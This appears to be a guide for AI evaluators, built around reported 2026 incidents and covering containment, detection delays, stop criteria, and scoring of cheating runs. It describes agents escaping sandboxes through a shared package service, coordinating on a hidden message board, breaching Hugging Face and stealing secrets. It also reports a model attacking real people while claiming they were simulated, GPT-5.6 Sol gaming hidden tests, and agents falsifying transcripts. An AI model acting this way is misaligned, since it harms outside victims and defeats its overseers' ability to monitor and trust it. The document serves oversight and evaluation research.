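On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of Mythos 5's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. As in the real incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

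AISI's accompanying post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

If a live monitor accepts an agent's claim that its targets are simulated, it may let an attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. A live monitor should likewise judge the target against the written scope, whatever the agent says about it.

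Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the decline in attacks. If awareness explains it, the lower rates may not carry over to real systems.

Models still take harmful actions too often for an evaluator to rely on them to behave safely. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Newer models from other developers do not necessarily behave better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

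### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's incident developed over about two months, and staff saw several warning signs before the attack. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many were not allowed to use the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. But many runs shared this service, and it had internet access.

Agents began using the service as a message board during training in May. On 12 May, one left a note asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. The table shows the signals that followed and how OpenAI responded, according to its technical report.

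| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation and found the message board; on-call staff advised that stopping was not required |
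| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service late on 4 July | OpenAI took the service offline, saved its storage, revoked credentials and began a rebuild |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed its security evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and created a new message board | The evaluations continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
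| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July.

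The on-call staff made the most consequential decision on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. They had diagnosed the activity correctly, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped. The agents were attacking the shared service rather than their assigned targets, and they had obtained administrator rights on it the day before. The forbidden internet access observed in late May would have been another reason to stop. The attacks may have looked less alarming because agents in a security evaluation are supposed to attack things.

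OpenAI's report does not explain why the staff considered a stop unnecessary. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, criticises the report for containing essentially no reasoning by employees. The omission makes it hard for other evaluators to tell whether the staff lacked information, authority or a clear rule.

The restart on 7 July was the second missed opportunity. OpenAI had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights and removed the shared credential from new runs. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. But agents still had difficult or impossible tasks and could still contact one another through a shared service. They reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

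The scale then grew quickly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, because they believed it would check whether they had found their answers in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

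Impossible tasks contributed to the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, ExploitGym. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Stopping early would therefore probably have prevented few legitimate successes. In similar evaluations, long runs on tasks that no model has solved are good candidates for closer monitoring or early stopping.

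### Why OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the agents

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the evaluation without the filters that block dangerous security work in its products. It also left out the products' system prompts and their "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored the reasoning of many models during training and of most internal coding agents, but did not run those monitors on these evaluations.

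After the incident, OpenAI tested the missing protections. In preliminary experiments, the prompts and scaffold from its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its original level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The product prompt may also change how hard an agent tries, so evaluators who add it should check that it doesn't reduce legitimate performance. Auto-review interferes less because the agent can work normally until it attempts a risky call.

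OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors' recall of this kind of behaviour, so the result is a poor guide to how they would perform on an unfamiliar attack. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did so on 27 June.

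### How long detection took

The three organisations differed greatly in how long they took to detect the activity.

| Incident | First activity | Detection | Approximate delay | What led to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | A security alert about Tor traffic |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | A security alert about other activity by agents |
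| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | 3 months | A search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 7 months | The collection of transcripts for METR |

OpenAI took 54 days to begin shutting down the evaluation for good if the count starts on 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the package service. Staff noticed some of the activity around that date, so most of the delay was in recognising the problem and deciding what to do.

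Even AISI's three-day delay would have been too long to prevent most of the damage in these cases. An alert that late could have come after most or all of Anthropic's runs had finished. A monitor meant to prevent harm has to flag the activity within minutes, and somebody has to act on the flag soon after.

A delay in responding to an alert gives agents time to do more damage. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a storage system, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. AISI contained its incident in only an hour, though it had far fewer runs to stop.

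### Outside reviews and changes since

Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, which was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. The official scope began on 26 June, but the reviewers concentrated on the later dates.

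The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies, so it explains why the agents attacked much more fully than why people did not stop them. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argued that the review should not be called independent because of this right. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers. The narrow scope is probably a greater weakness than the redactions, because it left the most important human decisions unexamined.

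METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four of the company's incidents and initially runs for eight weeks. AISI also announced plans for METR to review its incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. METR would prefer that independent researchers carry out those investigations, or at least review them.

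OpenAI now requires staff to monitor reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

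This rule would have required a different decision on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed the alert was real. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets. In August, OpenAI was also developing tools to halt every evaluation of a given type and to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

Anthropic's new practices for outside evaluators include continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor must have the written scope of the exercise, and it should alert a person and end the run if the agent leaves that scope. When Anthropic tested its own monitors on its past incidents, the live ones caught the behaviour reliably, while those that read transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic built the live monitors after most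 of the incidents were known.

In response to its incident, AISI started building real-time monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Evaluators therefore need a plan for when those controls fail.

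### A response procedure

**Write the stop criteria before the first run.** They should specify which events stop one run and which stop every related run. OpenAI plans to base its triggers on severity and include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised communication between runs. For a security evaluation without internet access, the criteria might look like this:

| Event | Automatic response | Decision for a person |
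|---|---|---|
| The gateway rejects one request to an outside address | Record it | None |
| The agent keeps trying to get past the gateway | Pause the run | Whether the task is broken or the agent is trying to escape |
| The agent reaches an outside address | End the run and cancel its credentials | Whether any related run can safely continue |
| Separate runs exchange messages | Pause every run that shares the service | Whether to shut down the service |
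| The agent tries to alter the logs or the monitor | End the run | Whether earlier results are still reliable |

The criteria should require responders to give a reason for dismissing an alert. In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that people had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. If responders must show that an alert is false before letting a run continue, they cannot note that the activity is real and leave the run going.

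**An evaluation should have a named person who can stop it.** That person needs a deputy and the authority to act without asking the team that wants the results. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Staffing a desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time people. A small evaluator without that many staff could run its riskiest tests only during working hours, or have the system end a run automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

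Ending the agent's loop may leave background processes running and credentials active. Responders should cut network access, cancel the credentials and isolate the machines, then copy everything before they clean up so that they don't destroy evidence. On 5 July, OpenAI saved the package service's storage before the rebuild that cleared the message board.

Clean-up matters because later agents can use what earlier ones leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Some agents in AISI's incident also used accounts that an earlier agent had created.

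Investigators should preserve infrastructure logs as well as transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the changes the researchers saw were small. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but an outside record of processes and connections would help settle any doubt.

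After an alert, the search for related runs should cover those with the same model, task, shared services or outside partner, including runs that finished before the alert. AISI used automated scans and expert readers to review all 122 runs from the evaluation, then widened the search. Checking what is still running also helps. OpenAI's teams had reported all workloads for the affected model family shut down by 23 July, but the company found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

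Evaluators should **notify anyone affected** as soon as they have good evidence of contact, without waiting to learn why the agent acted. Victims may not have noticed anything, as in two of Anthropic's incidents. They may also have evidence that the evaluator lacks. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. This helped both companies establish that they were investigating the same attack. AISI informed GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted.

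**Restarting the evaluation should be a separate decision.** Whoever approves it should see every earlier signal, an explanation for each, and the result of a new containment test. They should also check that the tasks are solvable and that agents have a way to give up. If separate runs exchanged messages and nobody can explain how or why, the evaluation should not restart.

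## Scoring and reporting the results after review

After reviewers have labelled the runs, the evaluator has to decide how the labels affect the score. Two evaluators with the same logs and labels can publish very different scores, depending on what they do with the flagged runs.

### How to treat a flagged run

In this invented example, an agent attempts 20 tasks five times each, and the grader records 58 passes in 100 runs. Reviewers find two problems:

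- On two hard tasks, the agent passed all ten runs by copying the answer from a file that the designers had left in the sandbox.
- Two other tasks need a software package that the sandbox lacks, so all ten runs failed.

The other 80 runs contain 48 legitimate passes and 32 failures. The evaluator then deletes the file, installs the package and repeats the 20 affected runs. This time the agent passes three of the ten runs on the hard tasks and six of the ten on the repaired ones.

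| Treatment | Passes | Runs counted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the grader's original marks | 58 | 100 | 58% |
| Count cheating as failure, keep the broken tasks | 48 | 100 | 48% |
| Count cheating as failure, discard the broken tasks | 48 | 90 | 53% |
| Discard the cheating runs and the broken tasks | 48 | 80 | 60% |
| Fix the problems and repeat the affected runs | 57 | 100 | 57% |

**Counting cheating as failure** gives the agent no reward for cheating, but can understate the agent's ability. Here the agent could solve the hard tasks honestly about three times in ten, but it gets no credit for that. The penalty is also hard to defend if the prompt didn't prohibit the shortcut, in which case the evaluator should clarify the rule and repeat the run.

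**Discarding the runs** produces the highest score in the table, above the original 58%, although ten of the original passes were worthless. The score is accurate only if the discarded runs would have turned out like the rest. Agents often cheat when they cannot solve a task as intended, so discarding those runs tends to remove the hardest tasks. If this agent had also cheated in the 32 runs it failed, discarding would leave 48 passes in 48 runs, a perfect score. Discarding is fairer for broken tasks, because the agent had no influence over which tasks were broken.

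When violations are rare, as in the cases where CAISI suggests discarding them, it makes little difference whether they are discarded or counted as failures. If an agent has a recorded pass rate of 50% and 0.3% of all runs are successful cheats, as on Cybench, the corrected rate is 49.7% with cheating counted as failure and 49.8% with those runs discarded. At the 4.8% that CAISI found on CVE-Bench, the two rates are 45.2% and 47.5%.

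**Repeating the runs after a fix** usually gives the best estimate, but it takes a lot of work. The evaluator has to repeat every run of a changed task, including the ones that looked fine, because repeating only the failures would inflate the score. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a task would pass 75% of the time if it got a second attempt after each failure. The evaluator also has to run every other agent in the comparison on the repaired task, and someone has to review the new runs, since an agent may find another shortcut.

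The roughly 1,000 runs in one of METR's standard evaluations take about a day in theory. But the whole process normally takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks and tasks need fixing, so METR often has to restart runs.

If only the grader was wrong, the evaluator can apply a corrected grader to the saved answers without rerunning the agent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two cases of faulty grading. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

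Once reviewers have labelled the runs, reporting the score under more than one treatment takes almost no extra work. Counting failed attempts to cheat as cheating can also change the score. If five of the 32 failures in the example were such attempts, discarding them too would raise the score from 60% to 64%.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three results so far apart that it would not endorse any of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

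For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time in minutes, the agent's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

where *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data. The chance is 50% when a = b log₂ t, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. Because *a* and *b* are in an exponent, a moderate change in the pass rates can multiply the horizon. With *b* at 0.5, for instance, adding 1 to *a* raises a 50% chance of success to 73% and makes the horizon four times as long.

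METR flags possible cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, that decision determined the result, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
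| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold.

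Discarding these attempts left no data for several especially informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. Counting them as successes produced a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Even the standard estimate is uncertain, since its confidence interval extends to 40 hours and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Of the three figures, 11.3 hours best describes what the model achieved within the rules. It is a poor upper limit on the model's ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have honestly solved some of the tasks where it used shortcuts if those shortcuts had not been available. This matters when a test is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous.

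METR therefore relied on further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied some of the evidence, and a long-term trend is little help in spotting a model that departs from it.

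METR also found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring and METR's tests could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably catch more serious misconduct too. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate in a report therefore means little unless readers know how much cheating the review would have caught.

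The time-horizon method also affects how readers should interpret the estimate. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the estimates.

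According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November version of METR's tests adds tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The additional long tasks should ease the shortage of data at the top of the range, but the evaluators still have to decide how to score cheating on them.

### The τ-Bench Airline case

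Broken tasks can distort a score as much as cheating can. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-Bench's airline tasks, examining results from 13 agents serving simulated customers. The agents' models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The benchmark's usual measure is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and succeeds on *c* of them, the estimate for five attempts is

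C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(c, 5) is the number of ways to choose five of the *c* successes. The final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on seven of eight attempts at a task gets 21/56, or 0.375, for that task, although its ordinary pass rate is 88%. Faulty grading is therefore particularly damaging, because one wrongly rejected attempt can remove most of the credit for a task.

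The review found 25 faulty tasks. In one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. In another, the date of birth in the answer key differed from the one the agent's tools returned.

The score rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when Kirgis and colleagues excluded these tasks, which implies that the average score on them was 1.6%. The rise came entirely from removing low-scoring tasks from the average.

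The agents might not score 40.0% on a repaired version of all 50 tasks, because some of the faulty tasks may also be unusually hard, and the search for faults began with tasks that agents rarely solved. Repairing the tasks and repeating the runs would give a better estimate. Another team might also exclude different tasks, since Amazon's reviewers did not flag all the same ones. Kirgis and colleagues published their verdict and reason for each task, so readers can recalculate the result with their own exclusions.

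The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press the agent for something the policy forbade. An LLM reviewer looked for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. It did not count violations that the customer had not asked for or that came from an unrelated mistake by the agent.

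Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same score for succeeding on all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to make improper concessions. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, an airline comparing them on the benchmark score alone would have had no reason to prefer either. Publishing the rate of improper concessions next to the score would have shown a difference that could cost the airline money.

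### What a report should disclose

A reader should be able to tell what the agent could do, how carefully people or software checked its behaviour, and how much the score depends on the evaluator's choices. For the invented evaluation of 100 runs, a short disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Affordances | Shell, Python and read-only package downloads; tests from every machine found no other outside connection |
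| Rules | Full prompt attached; the original had no rule against reading answer files |
| Disabled safeguards | None |
| Model and scaffold | Exact versions attached; settings chosen on five separate practice tasks |
| Budget | 2 million tokens and one submission per run |
| Runs | 100 original runs and 20 repeats; none missing |
| Share reviewed | Two people independently read all 120 transcripts |
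| Error rates of the review | Each reader found 9 of 10 known bad runs added to the set and wrongly flagged 1 of 50 acceptable ones |
| Cheating found | 10 of the 58 original passes and none of the 42 original failures |
| Treatment of flagged runs | Repeated after a fix, giving 57%; 48% with cheating counted as failure and the broken tasks kept |
| Outside control | The developer checked the report for confidential information and requested no changes |

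A larger evaluation needs more detail about its review, because "we reviewed the transcripts" could mean that someone read only ten of them. If an LLM reviewer read every transcript and people read only the flagged ones, the report should state how many each read, name the reviewing model and include its written criteria. It should also give the LLM reviewer's recall and false-positive rate, with the number of labelled runs used to calculate each.

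Evaluators should publish the exact prompt because small changes to it can have a large effect on the results. METR believes that the wording of its tasks and scaffold prompts can influence how often a model cheats. peralice tested this by adding one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single environment, but they suggest that one sentence could lead two evaluators to rank the same models very differently.

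CAISI, which is part of NIST, encourages evaluators to describe their review methods whenever they report agent results. If they can't share transcripts, it suggests that they at least describe how they configured the runs and looked for cheating. CAISI calls its conclusions preliminary. It does not suggest publishing the review's error rates, although readers need them to judge how reliable a finding of "no cheating" is.

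Evaluators should also list later corrections. METR keeps a dated record of changes to its time horizons, including a March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Evaluators should report inconclusive results too, because models that cheat a lot could disappear from comparisons if only clean results were published. Readers learned much more from METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol than they would have from a missing entry.

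### What published logs let outsiders find

A disclosure can cover only problems the evaluator knows about. Logs let others look for problems nobody had thought of when the results came out, as happened with SWE-bench.

A SWE-bench task gives the agent a copy of a software project from before its developers fixed a bug. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Kahn, Kreuk and others that agents could find later versions of the code in the project's git history and copy the fix.

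The SWE-bench repository hosts logs and transcripts from entries on its public leaderboard. According to CAISI, this allowed community members to assess how much the loophole had affected the results. They did not need to rerun the agents, which would have been expensive and perhaps impossible if a developer had withdrawn the model.

To make this kind of check, a reviewer would search each transcript for commands that display later changes, see whether the output contained the fix, and compare that fix with the agent's submission. With the grader's decision for each run, the reviewer could then recalculate an entry's score under any of the treatments described earlier. The method fails if the published transcript omits command output, because a command alone does not show what the agent learned.

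### Publishing logs or restricting access

Published logs can spoil the test for later models. A successful transcript may contain both the task and a complete solution, which a future model could learn during training or look up during an evaluation. GPT-5 looked up a solution when it downloaded a walkthrough of a Cybench challenge. This required internet access, unlike the git loophole, where the answer was already in the sandbox.

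Developers may object to publishing transcripts for commercial reasons, and transcripts can contain personal data. Removing names and passwords helps with privacy but does little to prevent contamination, because the transcripts still contain the solution.

CAISI suggests publishing logs from a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private for future tests. A subset is good for revealing problems that affect every run, such as a wrong network setting or a faulty prompt, but much less reliable for finding a loophole in particular tasks. If two tasks out of 100 have a loophole and the evaluator publishes logs for ten chosen at random, there is only about a 19% chance that the ten include either of them. The evaluator should choose the tasks by a random method announced in advance, so that nobody can suspect it of leaving out embarrassing ones.

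Evaluators can use restricted, or "gated", access for the remaining logs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that developers make logs available this way whenever they release a model with benchmark results. They also propose a public register of known problems with each benchmark. A register would let evaluators learn about a loophole without seeing confidential transcripts, but it should not describe an unfixed loophole in enough detail for an agent to exploit it.

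When only selected evaluators get access, the public has to trust them, so the terms of their agreement matter. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR understood this approval to be only a check for confidential information, and did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR acknowledged this in the report and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

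METR had better terms for its later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

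Readers still could not check the missing evidence, but they could see which conclusions relied on it. Agreements for access to evaluation logs should include the same rights. They should also let the outside reviewers choose which runs to read, because otherwise a developer could withhold the most important transcripts without redacting anything.
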